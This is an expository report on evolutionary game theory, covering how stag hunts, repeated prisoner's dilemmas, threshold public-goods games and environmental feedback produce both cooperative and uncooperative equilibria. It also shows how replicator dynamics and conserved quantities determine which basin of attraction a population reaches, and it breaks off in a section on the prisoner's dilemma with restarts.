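# Cooperative and uncooperative equilibria in the same evolutionary game, and which one a population reaches

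## Two stable outcomes in one population

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour. Social scientists later applied it to customs and norms, which people pass on by imitation and teaching rather than by birth. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), a survey of the mathematics, describes its subject as a feedback loop in which the mix of behaviours in a population determines how well each one succeeds, and that success determines how the mix changes.

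In many models of cooperation, that loop has two stable outcomes, one in which most of the population cooperates and one in which hardly anyone does. Two populations with the same kinds of members, rules and rewards can then reach opposite outcomes only because one started with a few more cooperators. The smallest model in which this happens has two strategies and four payoffs.

### Four payoffs, two games

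A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In a simple example, two players each either cooperate or defect. A player earns R (the reward) for cooperating with a cooperator, S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, T (the temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, and P (the punishment) when both defect.

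In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, for example T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. With these values, a defector gets 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 against another defector. Defecting therefore gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, and two players who reason this way get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. If they play only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone. It is also a strict equilibrium, because a player who switches alone does worse.

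Now lower T from 5 to 3 and leave the other three payoffs as they were.

| Your strategy | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 2 |

A player who defects against a cooperator now earns 3 instead of 4, so mutual cooperation has become a strict equilibrium. Mutual defection remains a strict equilibrium, because a lone cooperator among defectors still earns 0 instead of 2.

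This game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can take a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them could run off after a passing hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used it to model how societies come to cooperate. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) also found the game in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where rowing is worth the effort only if the other man rows too. He argued that the obstacle to cooperation is self-interest in the prisoner's dilemma but risk in the stag hunt, since a player who trusts the partner does best by cooperating. He also argued that a prisoner's dilemma repeated between the same players can turn into a stag hunt.

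Skyrms's payoffs are 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other hunter does. The game in the table differs slightly, because a hare hunter earns 3 if the other hunter hunts stag but only 2 if both hunt hare. Skyrms allows for this kind of competition over hares and still calls the game a stag hunt.

### The replicator equation and the threshold

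To get from two players to a population, suppose that a very large number of people meet in random pairs and play this game, and let x be the share who cooperate. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x. The average payoffs of the two strategies are then

C(x) = xR + (1 − x)S, which in the example is 4x

D(x) = xT + (1 − x)P, which in the example is 2 + x

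The standard rule for how x changes is the replicator equation. In words, the share of a strategy grows at a rate equal to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the population average, and shrinks when its payoff falls short of that average. In symbols, with M(x) for the average payoff of the whole population,

dx/dt = x [C(x) − M(x)]

Since M(x) = xC(x) + (1 − x)D(x), the bracket equals (1 − x)[C(x) − D(x)], and so

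dx/dt = x(1 − x)[C(x) − D(x)]

Biologists read the replicator equation as a model of reproduction, with payoffs as numbers of offspring, but it also describes copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a result by the economist Karl Schlag, who showed that a population as a whole follows the equation if each player occasionally picks another at random, compares payoffs, and, if the other did better, adopts their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

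The factor x(1 − x) is never negative, so the sign of C(x) − D(x) decides which way the population moves. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 the difference is x − 2, which is negative for every possible x, and cooperators dwindle from any mixed starting point. (A population of cooperators only would stay as it is, because it contains no defector to copy, but a single defector is enough to undo it.) In general the difference is

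C(x) − D(x) = x(R − T) − (1 − x)(P − S)

and it equals zero at

x* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

In this formula, R − T is what a player loses by being the only defector among cooperators, and P − S is what a player loses by being the only cooperator among defectors. When both are positive, as in any stag hunt, x* lies between 0 and 1. Cooperation spreads if the share of cooperators is above x* and dies out if it is below. With the example's numbers, x* = 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

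| Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | decline |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | decline |
| 66.7% | 2.67 | 2.67 | stay level |
| 70% | 2.8 | 2.7 | grow |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.9 | grow |

A population that starts with 60% cooperators ends up with only defectors, and one that starts with 70% ends up with only cooperators. The initial advantage is small, 0.2 for defectors at 60% and 0.1 for cooperators at 70%, but it grows as the population moves away from the threshold of two thirds. A population exactly at the threshold would stay there, though the slightest disturbance would send it toward one of these outcomes.

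Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, sorts games with two strategies into four kinds by the signs of R − T and P − S. If R − T is negative and P − S is positive, defection takes over from any starting mixture. If the signs are reversed, cooperation does. If both are negative, each strategy does best when it is rare, and the population settles at a stable mixture. The outcome depends on the starting mixture only when both are positive, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call bistability. Hauert's formula for the balance point, S/(T + S − 1), looks different because he fixes R at 1 and P at 0. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the example and halving the result gives R = 1, T = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −1, and his formula then also yields 2/3.

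An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a population reaches that outcome, and the boundary between two basins is the separatrix. Here the possible states form a line from 0 to 1, and the separatrix is the point x*. The cooperative basin runs from 2/3 to 1, one third of the line.

That fraction applies to a single population in which everyone can meet everyone. If the two players come from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, each group has its own share of cooperators, and the possible states fill a square. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) gives an exact calculation for a stag hunt with the same payoff differences as the example, 1 and 2. The cooperative basin covers about 0.264 of the square, somewhat less than a third.

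### Stable does not mean easy to reach

Much of the classical theory concerns whether an established strategy can resist invasion by others. Its central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). A strategy S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, either S earns more against S than T does, or the two earn the same against S and S earns more against T than T does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is equivalent to having an invasion barrier, a positive share of newcomers below which the established strategy always earns more than they do. Every strict equilibrium is an ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that, under the replicator equation, a population returns to a strict equilibrium after a small disturbance.

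In the example, both cooperation and defection are evolutionarily stable. All-cooperate withstands an influx of defectors of up to one third, and all-defect withstands an influx of cooperators of up to two thirds. The definition of evolutionary stability requires only that such a barrier exist, however small. If T rises from 3 to 3.9, defecting against a cooperator is almost as good as cooperating. All-cooperate is still a strict equilibrium and an ESS, but cooperation now takes over only if cooperators start above 2/2.1, or about 95%, of the population, so fewer than one starting point in twenty leads to cooperation. If R rises to 21 instead, with T still at 3, the threshold drops to 10%. Both outcomes are evolutionarily stable in all three games, so a test for stability does not distinguish the games.

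One might hope to learn more from how quickly a population recovers after a small disturbance. Close to all-cooperate, the replicator equation shrinks a small group of defectors at a rate of R − T, which is 1 in the example. But a game with R − T = 1 and P − S = 99 has exactly the same recovery rate there, and its cooperative basin is 1% of the line. The rate at one equilibrium leaves the basin open because the basin also depends on what happens at the far end, where P − S governs recovery. (The two rates together do fix the threshold in a two-strategy game, as the formula for x* shows.)

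Local stability does not determine basin size outside game theory either. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) includes three systems that respond identically to tiny disturbances but have basins of quite different sizes. In a stag hunt, the basins can also change while the stable outcomes stay the same. In *Compartment model of strategy-dependent time delays in replicator dynamics* (2024), each strategy has its own time delay, and lengthening one strategy's delay shrinks the basin of the state in which everyone follows it. Universal defection remains stable however long the delay.

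### The better outcome and the safer bet

In a stag hunt where everyone earns 4 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, the cooperative equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning it gives everyone the most. But defecting is the better choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Against someone equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on average and defecting earns (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium whose strategy earns more in this comparison risk-dominant.

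With two strategies, risk dominance also identifies the larger basin. A strategy's expected payoff against a fifty-fifty opponent equals its average payoff in a population that is half cooperators. If defectors earn more in that population, the midpoint of the line lies in their basin, which runs unbroken from 0 and so covers more than half the line. Defection is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S, which rearranges to P − S > R − T, exactly the condition for x* to exceed one half. This condition does not depend on R > P, the inequality that makes cooperation payoff-dominant. In the example, R would have to rise from 4 to 5 to make the two basins equal.

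The threshold is the same under any rule by which the strategy that currently earns more spreads, not just the replicator equation. One such rule is best-response dynamics, in which a few players at a time switch to whichever strategy earns the most. Golman and Page (2009), in *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions*, therefore treat the way people learn as irrelevant in games with only two strategies, and add more strategies to make it matter.

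Some writers define the risk-dominant strategy as the one with the larger basin, as in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018). This definition agrees with the payoff-based one under the usual dynamics but can differ from it under others. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) keeps the replicator equation but weights payoffs by the logarithms of the other player's probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. In a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0 and T = P = 3, suppose both sides start with the same probability of cooperating. Under the standard equation, they end up hunting stag if that probability is above 3/5. With the logarithms, the threshold x solves x² = (1 − x)³, which gives about 0.43, so most starting points lead to stag. Hunting hare is still risk-dominant,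 because risk dominance depends only on the payoffs. This dynamic is unusual (cooperation also wins in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma under it), so the result is weak evidence about real populations, but it does show that the basins depend on the rule of change as well as the game.

### Which outcome, and how likely

Models built to explain real cooperation often have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium. Masuda and Nakamura (2012), in *Coevolution of Trustful Buyers and Cooperative Sellers in the Trust Game*, studied an online marketplace in which sellers carry reputations. At one equilibrium, buyers buy and most sellers ship the goods. At the other, nobody buys, and any seller who got an order would cheat. They proved that the cooperative equilibrium is stable but noted that this left open which of the two a market was more likely to reach. They therefore ran the replicator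 dynamics from starting points spread evenly over all possible states and measured the share that ended in cooperation. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* takes the same approach with ten million random starting points. When one of the games in that model is a stag hunt, only a narrow range of starting points leads to the cooperative outcomes, and a population that begins with all strategies equally common does not reach them.

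For the stag hunt in the table, this measure is one third. That is the probability of cooperation if every starting share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It does not apply to a population in which cooperation is a new idea, because such a population starts near zero. Skyrms concluded that a population cannot get from there to the stag-hunting equilibrium under replicator dynamics. So the existence of a stable cooperative outcome doesn't settle which outcome a population reaches, or how likely that outcome is before we know the population's starting share.

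## Where the cooperative equilibrium comes from

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Real situations that tempt people to defect often have features that the one-shot game leaves out. The same partners may meet again, a joint project may fail unless enough people take part, or today's behaviour may change how much there is to share tomorrow. Any of these can create a cooperative equilibrium alongside the uncooperative one.

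### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma and, after each round, go on to another round with probability δ. They play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 rounds if δ = 0.5 and 10 rounds if δ = 0.9. The payoffs are the usual textbook values, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Some of the population play Always Defect. The others play Tit-for-Tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move.

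Two Tit-for-Tat players always cooperate, so each earns R in every round. A Tit-for-Tat player who meets Always Defect earns S in the first round and P from then on, because both players defect after the first round. The defector earns T in the first round and P after that. Two defectors earn P in every round. These payoffs can be compared using the average payoff per round, in which the first round has weight 1 − δ and all the later rounds together have weight δ.

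| Your strategy | Partner plays Tit-for-Tat | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | R = 3 | (1 − δ)S + δP = δ |
| Always Defect | (1 − δ)T + δP = 5 − 4δ | P = 1 |

The repeated game is now a two-by-two table like the one for the stag hunt, and the same threshold formula applies to it, with x as the share who play Tit-for-Tat. A lone defector among Tit-for-Tat players loses 3 − (5 − 4δ) = 4δ − 2. A lone Tit-for-Tat player among defectors loses 1 − δ. So

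x* = (1 − δ) / [(4δ − 2) + (1 − δ)] = (1 − δ) / (3δ − 1)

Cooperation is an equilibrium only if 4δ − 2 is positive, which means δ is above 0.5. For other payoffs, the condition is δ > (T − R)/(T − P). Below the threshold, defectors take over from any mixture, just as in a single meeting. Above it, all-Tit-for-Tat and all-defect are both strict equilibria, as long as these are the only two strategies.

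| δ | Average number of rounds | Threshold x* | Share of starting points that lead to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none | 0% |
| 0.55 | 2.2 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

At δ = 0.6 the two basins are equal in size, and above that Tit-for-Tat is risk-dominant. Always Defect remains an equilibrium at any δ, however, because a lone Tit-for-Tat player loses P − S in the first round. Longer relationships make that loss small compared with the rest of the payoff but can't remove it.

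The same calculation works for a fixed number of rounds n, with 1/n in place of 1 − δ. The threshold becomes 1/(2n − 3), which is one third for three rounds and one fifth for four. Schweitzer and Behera (2012), in *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, found the same 20% for four rounds, and found that Tit-for-Tat needs at least three rounds to take over. With two rounds, a defector earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3 per round against Tit-for-Tat, exactly what Tit-for-Tat players earn from each other. However, if the players know which round is the last, someone who plays Tit-for-Tat until then and defects at the end does better against Tit-for-Tat than another Tit-for-Tat player does. With a constant δ, players never know in advance that a round is the last.

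The 80% basin at four rounds also depends on there being only two strategies. When Schweitzer and Behera added Always Cooperate, about half of the possible starting mixtures led to defection, instead of a fifth. Adding cooperators helps defection because defectors earn 5 in every round against someone who never retaliates. For example, a population with 25% Tit-for-Tat and 75% Always Defect is above the 20% threshold and ends up cooperating. If unconditional cooperators replace 30 percentage points of those defectors, leaving 45%, the defectors gain share from the cooperators, the share of Tit-for-Tat falls below 20% within about five generations, and the population ends in universal defection. Adding a fourth strategy, which starts by defecting and then does the opposite of the partner's last move, made the defection basin slightly larger than the cooperative one. With either three or four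 strategies, the defection basin became very small as the number of rounds grew without limit.

### Projects that need a minimum number of contributors

In Etosha National Park in Namibia, some lionesses attack a group of prey from the sides and drive it toward others lying in wait. One or two lionesses cannot hunt this way, three can, and four do it better. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) used this case to introduce a stag hunt for groups, in which a minimum number of members must contribute before anyone benefits.

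A simple version shows how a minimum creates a cooperative equilibrium. Suppose groups of five form at random from a large population in which a share x contribute. Each member of a group gains b if at least three of the five contribute, and each contributor pays c whether or not the project succeeds. If you are one of the five, your contribution makes a difference only when exactly two of the other four contribute. With fewer than two the project fails anyway, and with three or more it succeeds without you. There are six ways to pick two people out of four, so the probability that you make the difference is 6x²(1 − x)², and the expected gain from contributing is

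6x²(1 − x)²b − c

Under the replicator equation, the share of contributors, x, grows when the expected net gain from contributing is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The net gain is negative when almost nobody contributes, because the project will fail regardless, and when almost everybody does, because the project will succeed regardless. In between, it can be positive. It is zero where x(1 − x) = √(c/(6b)). If c/b = 0.24, the right-hand side is 0.2 and the solutions are x ≈ 0.28 and x ≈ 0.72.

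The lower solution is the threshold. A population that starts below it loses all its contributors. One that starts above it moves to 0.72, even from 0.9, because at that level most contributions don't affect whether a group reaches the minimum. The cooperative outcome is therefore a mixture of contributors and free riders, in which everyone earns about 0.69b on average and about 87% of groups reach the minimum. If everyone contributed, they would earn 0.76b each, but a single free rider would earn the full b, so full contribution is not an equilibrium. The mixture is not a strict equilibrium either, because someone who switches strategy does neither better nor worse. It is stable because a rise in the number of contributors makes contributing less worthwhile, and a fall makes it more so.

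The largest value of 6x²(1 − x)² is 0.375, at x = 0.5. If c/b is above 0.375, contributing lowers a player's expected payoff at every x, and universal defection is the only stable outcome.

How many contributors the project needs affects both solutions. Keeping groups of five and c/b = 0.24, the same calculation gives:

| Contributors needed | Threshold | Stable cooperative share | Groups that succeed there |
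|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 30% | 83% |
| 2 | 8% | 51% | 82% |
| 3 | 28% | 72% | 87% |
| 4 | 49% | 92% | 95% |
| 5 | 70% | 100% | 100% |

If one contributor is enough, there is no bistability, because a lone contributor secures the benefit and earns b − c. If all five must contribute, full cooperation is a strict equilibrium and the game is a five-player stag hunt, with a cooperative basin of 30%. Requiring more contributors increases cooperation at the equilibrium but shrinks the basin around it. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, found this trade-off in the collective-risk dilemma, a game meant to model problems such as climate change.

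In their game each player starts with an endowment, and a contributor gives up a fraction c of it. If fewer than the required number contribute, every member of the group loses the remaining endowment with probability r. For groups of five that need three contributors, the gain from contributing, measured in endowments, is 6x²(1 − x)²r − c. When r = 1 this is the formula above, with the avoided loss as the benefit. The equilibria depend only on the ratio c/r. For a contribution of 24% of the endowment, this ratio is below 0.375 when the risk of loss is above 64%. At a 60% risk nobody contributes in the long run, whatever the starting point. Santos and Pacheco proved that the same pattern holds for any group larger than two in which the required number is more than one and less than the whole group. There is one unstable and one stable mixture if c/r is below a critical value, and neither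 if it is above.

Group size matters because a single contribution is less likely to be decisive in a larger group. If just over half the members must contribute, the highest possible chance of being decisive is 0.375 in a group of 5, about 0.18 in a group of 21 and about 0.08 in a group of 101. With a cost of 0.24b, only the group of 5 can have a cooperative equilibrium. Santos and Pacheco similarly concluded that several local climate agreements may have better prospects than one world summit. They also found that the cooperative basin grows slightly when groups of different sizes overlap in a network. Their model leaves out much that would matter to governments, such as how much to contribute (players contribute a set amount or nothing), so it is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

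The benefit can also grow with the number of contributors. In the stag hunt of Pacheco and colleagues, each contribution c is multiplied by a factor F and shared among all members if enough of them contribute, and is lost otherwise. With five members and a minimum of three contributors, free riding always gives the higher payoff if F is below about 3.3, so the population ends in full defection. At F = 4, a population that starts with more than 41% contributors settles at 82%, and one that starts below 41% ends in full defection. Once F is above 5, contributors get back more than c from their own contribution whenever the project succeeds, so free riding no longer gives a higher payoff in a successful group. At F = 6, every population that starts above 29% reaches full cooperation, and those that start below it still end in full defection.

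Both equilibria can also be stable without a sharp minimum. *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, 2005) models groups of size N in which each further contribution is worth w times as much as the one before. If k others contribute, your own contribution returns (b/N)wᵏ to you, where b is now the total benefit that the first contribution creates for the group. With w above 1, contributions reinforce each other. Contributing alone is a net loss if b/N is less than c, and contributing when everyone else does is a net gain if (b/N)wᴺ⁻¹ is more than c. When both conditions hold, so that 1 < cN/b < wᴺ⁻¹, all-cooperate and all-defect are both stable. The threshold x solves [1 + (w − 1)x]ᴺ⁻¹ = cN/b. For N = 5, w = 1.5 and cN/b = 2, it is about 38%.

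These games have a second equilibrium because a contribution is worth more when others contribute too, at least over some range. A strict minimum number of contributors is the extreme case. Members may also be able to find out whether enough others are willing to contribute before they commit, as in the signalling game in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015).

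### Feedback from a shared environment

So far the payoffs have stayed the same while the population changed. But in a fishery or on a shared pasture, defectors deplete the resource, which changes the payoffs of cooperation and defection. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that models of the collective-risk dilemma have also mostly kept the risk fixed, although countries' perception of it should shift as their policies do.

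In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) let both the risk and the cost respond to behaviour. Risk rises when there are many defectors and falls when there are many cooperators. The cost of contributing stays between a lower and an upper limit and rises with defection and with risk. The state of the population therefore has three dimensions: the share of contributors, the risk and the cost.

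In this model, the state where nobody contributes and risk and cost are both at their maximum is always stable. Near it, a single contribution almost never decides whether a group reaches its target, so it is a pure loss. Other stable outcomes can exist too. In one setting, groups of eight need five contributors, the endowment is 2, and the cost lies between 0.1 and 0.3. If the risk stays at certainty and the cost at 0.3, a population that starts above about 36% contributors settles at about 77%. If the cost instead stays at 0.1, a population that starts above about 24% settles at about 86%. For suitable feedback speeds, both mixtures are stable at once, along with universal defection.

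The boundary between those outcomes is a surface in three dimensions, so the starting share of contributors does not by itself determine which one a population reaches. Two populations that start with the same share can reach different outcomes because the cost of contributing is lower in one of them. Wang and colleagues infer that a temporary subsidy might move a population to a cooperative equilibrium, where it would stay after the subsidy ended. They also confirm the trade-off in the table above, in which a higher minimum number of contributors shrinks the cooperative basin but slightly raises the rate of success at the equilibrium.

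A smaller model makes it easier to see what feedback does to a game. In Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, the environment depends only on the current share of cooperators. When everyone cooperates, the payoffs are the usual R, S, T and P. When nobody does, the payoffs of the two strategies trade places, so a cooperator gets what a defector would have got and vice versa. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average. The advantage of cooperating then equals its ordinary advantage multiplied by 2x − 1:

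(2x − 1)[x(R − T) − (1 − x)(P − S)]

Above half, the population moves in the direction it would take with fixed payoffs, and below half it moves in the opposite direction. With R = 3 and S = 1, the outcomes are:

| Game | T | P | Stable outcomes with fixed payoffs | Stable outcomes with feedback | Boundary with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | all defect | half cooperate | none |
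| Snowdrift game (each strategy does best when rare) | 3.5 | 0 | two thirds cooperate | all defect, or two thirds cooperate | 1/2 |
| Harmony game (cooperating always pays) | 2 | 0 | all cooperate | all defect, or all cooperate | 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 2.5 | 2 | all defect, or all cooperate | half cooperate, or all cooperate | 2/3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma here, feedback replaces universal defection with a single stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, rather than adding a cooperative equilibrium alongside it. The population reaches this mixture from any mixed starting point. In the snowdrift and harmony games, which already have a cooperative equilibrium, feedback adds an uncooperative one. These games therefore also become bistable, and the population can reach either equilibrium depending on where it starts.

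I would not put much weight on the exact positions in the table. Chen and colleagues chose a complete reversal of payoffs partly to avoid adding parameters, and the boundary at one half follows from that choice. If payoffs changed less as the environment degraded, the boundary would move or disappear. Feedback can also prevent a population from settling down at all. The model in *Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation* (2026), which couples cooperation to a resource and its regulation, is bistable for some settings and cycles endlessly between crackdown and rebound for others.

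### An equilibrium with almost no basin

When the condition for a cooperative equilibrium is only just met, the equilibrium's basin can be tiny or large, depending on the mechanism. In the repeated game, the basin grows from zero size. At δ = 0.51 cooperation is already a strict equilibrium, but Tit-for-Tat must start with more than 92% of the population to take over. In the five-person game with a minimum of three, the basin is large as soon as it appears. There is no cooperative outcome at c/b = 0.38, but at 0.37 there is one that the population reaches from any starting share of cooperators above about 46%.

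An equilibrium can also remain stable while its basin disappears. *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) models a population that lives off a shared resource and grows to a carrying capacity K, the largest number that can live there. Cooperators restore the resource θ times as fast as defectors degrade it, so the resource improves whenever the share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ). This threshold is 40% when θ = 1.5, the value in most of the paper's simulations.

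The players face a prisoner's dilemma whether the resource is rich or poor, so the share of cooperators always falls. But all payoffs also carry a factor 1 − N/K, where N is the current size of the population. As N approaches K, the payoffs approach zero, the differences between them vanish, and the mix of strategies stops changing. If cooperators still make up more than 40% at that point, the resource recovers completely. If they make up less, it runs out. The outcome depends on the starting point even though the game itself never stops being a prisoner's dilemma. (With payoffs that favour cooperation when the resource is poor, a finite K can do the reverse and allow a collapse that would not happen in an unlimited population.)

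Cooperators survive in this model because selection stops when the population reaches its carrying capacity, and they never have an advantage over defectors. This is weak support for cooperation, since real populations at their carrying capacity still have births and deaths, and defectors would presumably keep gaining ground. The model is more useful for showing what happens as K grows. The factor 1 − N/K slows growth and selection equally, so the loss of cooperators depends mainly on how many times the population multiplies before it reaches K. A larger K gives defectors more time to spread, so a population needs more cooperators at the start to still have 40% at the end. The state with a full resource and a majority of cooperators is stable for any finite K, but the set of starting points that lead to it shrinks to nothing as K goes to infinity.

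## Finding the boundary and measuring the basins

With two strategies, a single number, x*, separates the cooperative basin from the uncooperative one. Once there is a third strategy, we need to know the whole mixture to predict the outcome, and the boundary runs through the space of all mixtures. In Schweitzer and Behera's four-round game, for example, replacing some of the defectors with unconditional cooperators turned a cooperative outcome into universal defection, even though the share of Tit-for-Tat stayed the same.

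### A curve through an unstable equilibrium

The possible mixtures of three strategies fill a triangle. At each corner everyone plays the same strategy, and along each edge one strategy is missing. The boundary between two basins is a curve. With four strategies, the mixtures fill a tetrahedron and the boundary is a surface. In general, the boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it divides.

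On the line, the boundary x* was itself an unstable equilibrium. In larger spaces, the boundary usually runs through an unstable equilibrium called a saddle, which attracts populations from some directions and repels them in others. A saddle is like a mountain pass, where a ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest, but a ball slightly to one side ends up in a valley. The boundary is the saddle's stable manifold, the set of starting points from which a population comes to rest at the saddle.

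*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three strategies, played in groups of five. Ordinary cooperators and "protective cooperators" each contribute 1 to a pot, which grows by a factor of 2.3 and is split equally among all five members. Defectors contribute nothing. Each group also risks a disaster in which every member loses 4. The risk is about 75% with one defector and 94% with two. Protective cooperators spend a further 0.4 each, and if a group has at least two of them, the risk falls by a fraction ω for every member, including defectors.

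When ω is 0.2, there are two stable outcomes, all ordinary cooperators and all defectors. On the edge between them, where there are no protective cooperators, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.46 to the contributor but also lowers their risk of disaster. By the model's formula, the lower risk offsets the loss when about 54% cooperate. This mixture is the saddle, and populations on the edge move away from it in both directions. If a few protective cooperators join, they die out because they pay 0.4 for protection that they are too rare to activate, and the population drifts back toward the edge. The curve of mixtures that drift exactly into the saddle separates the two basins.

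When ω rises above about 0.29, two more unstable equilibria appear inside the triangle. The stable outcomes remain the same, but the boundary changes shape. Unstable equilibria can therefore affect which populations end up cooperating, even though populations almost never settle at them.

### Quantities that stay constant along a path

In some games, algebra gives the exact boundary. Take the two-group version of the stag hunt from the beginning of the report. If p is the share of cooperators among buyers and q the share among sellers, the replicator equations are

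dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 2)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 2)

The saddle is at p = q = 2/3. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, by Ioannis Panageas and Georgios Piliouras, finds the boundary through a conserved quantity, a combination of p and q that keeps its starting value for as long as the population evolves. For this game it is

p²(1 − p) / [q²(1 − q)]

The logarithm of the numerator changes at the rate −(3p − 2)(3q − 2), and so does the logarithm of the denominator, so the ratio never changes. At the saddle it equals 1. A population that ends at the saddle must therefore have had a ratio of 1 from the start, which means that p²(1 − p) = q²(1 − q). This equation has two solutions. One is the diagonal p = q, along which populations move away from the saddle. The other is the boundary:

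q = ½[1 − p + √(1 + 2p − 3p²)]

The curve falls from q = 1 at p = 0 to q = 0 at p = 1. If half of the buyers cooperate, for example, more than 81% of the sellers must do so for the population to reach full cooperation. Integrating the curve gives an area of (9 + 2√3π)/27 ≈ 0.736 below it, which leaves the 0.264 quoted earlier for the cooperative basin.

Panageas and Piliouras prove that the boundary, made up of starting points that lead to unstable equilibria, has zero volume in coordination games on networks and in congestion games where the cost of a route or resource rises linearly with its number of users. In these games, the basins of the stable equilibria together make up the whole volume.

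Both classes belong to the potential games, in which a single function only rises, or only falls, along every path. When both players always receive the same payoff, their expected payoff is such a function. The function guarantees that the population settles instead of cycling forever, but it does not by itself give the basins, because two populations with the same value can reach different equilibria. The conserved quantity gives the basins because it identifies the path each population follows. For a network in which one central player deals with any number of others, Panageas and Piliouras found as many conserved quantities as neighbours and used them to build an algorithm that computes the outcome for any starting point without simulating the path.

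They also used the volumes to calculate players' average payoff. In the two-group stag hunt, a starting point drawn at random leads to a payoff of 4 with probability 0.264 and 2 with probability 0.736, or 2.53 on average. The best equilibrium pays about 1.6 times that average. In coordination games where one equilibrium pays 1, the other pays w and a mismatch pays nothing, the corresponding ratio is never above 1.21, however large w is, because a higher w also enlarges the basin of the better equilibrium. In a stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium has the smaller basin whenever it is the riskier one.

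### Ratios of strategy shares

Many games have neither a potential function nor a known conserved quantity. A third method works with the ratio of two strategies' shares. In the replicator equation, the population average cancels when one share is divided by another, which leaves

rate of change of ln(x₁/x₂) = payoff of strategy 1 − payoff of strategy 2

If strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 throughout some region, the ratio of their shares, x₁/x₂, can only rise while the population stays there. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, used this to prove where populations with four strategies end up. In one region, for example, one ratio only falls and another only rises, so both must approach constants, which confines the end of the path to a line segment. The interior of the space contains at most one equilibrium, so the population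 either reaches it or ends on the edge of the space.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, used the same kind of ratio to limit the size of a basin.

### The prisoner's dilemma with restarts

Tit-for-Tat works because a defector must keep facing the partner it cheated. If players can leave and start again with someone else, a defector can avoid punishment. In the model of Russell and colleagues, each player follows a fixed sequence of m moves and repeats the last move forever. Two players continue until their moves differ. They collect the payoffs for that round and then go back to the beginning of their sequences.

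Under this rule, a sequence that cooperates from the first round is easy to exploit, because a defector can take T in every round. Cooperation can be stable only if partners first go through some rounds of mutual defection, called a hazing period. Cheating then lowers the cheater's later payoffs, because the cheater must go through the hazing again.

Suppose m = 3, with the usual payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a discount factor δ of 0.9, so that each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. There are eight sequences. The two that matter most are DDD, which is Always Defect, and DDC, which defects twice and then cooperates for good. When they meet, they agree for two rounds and differ in the third, where the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Then both start again. With δ as the weight of the future, as in the Tit-for-Tat calculation, the average payoffs per round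 are:

| Your sequence | Partner plays DDC | Partner plays DDD |
|---|---|---|
| DDC | 2.62 | 0.70 |
| DDD | 2.20 | 1.00 |

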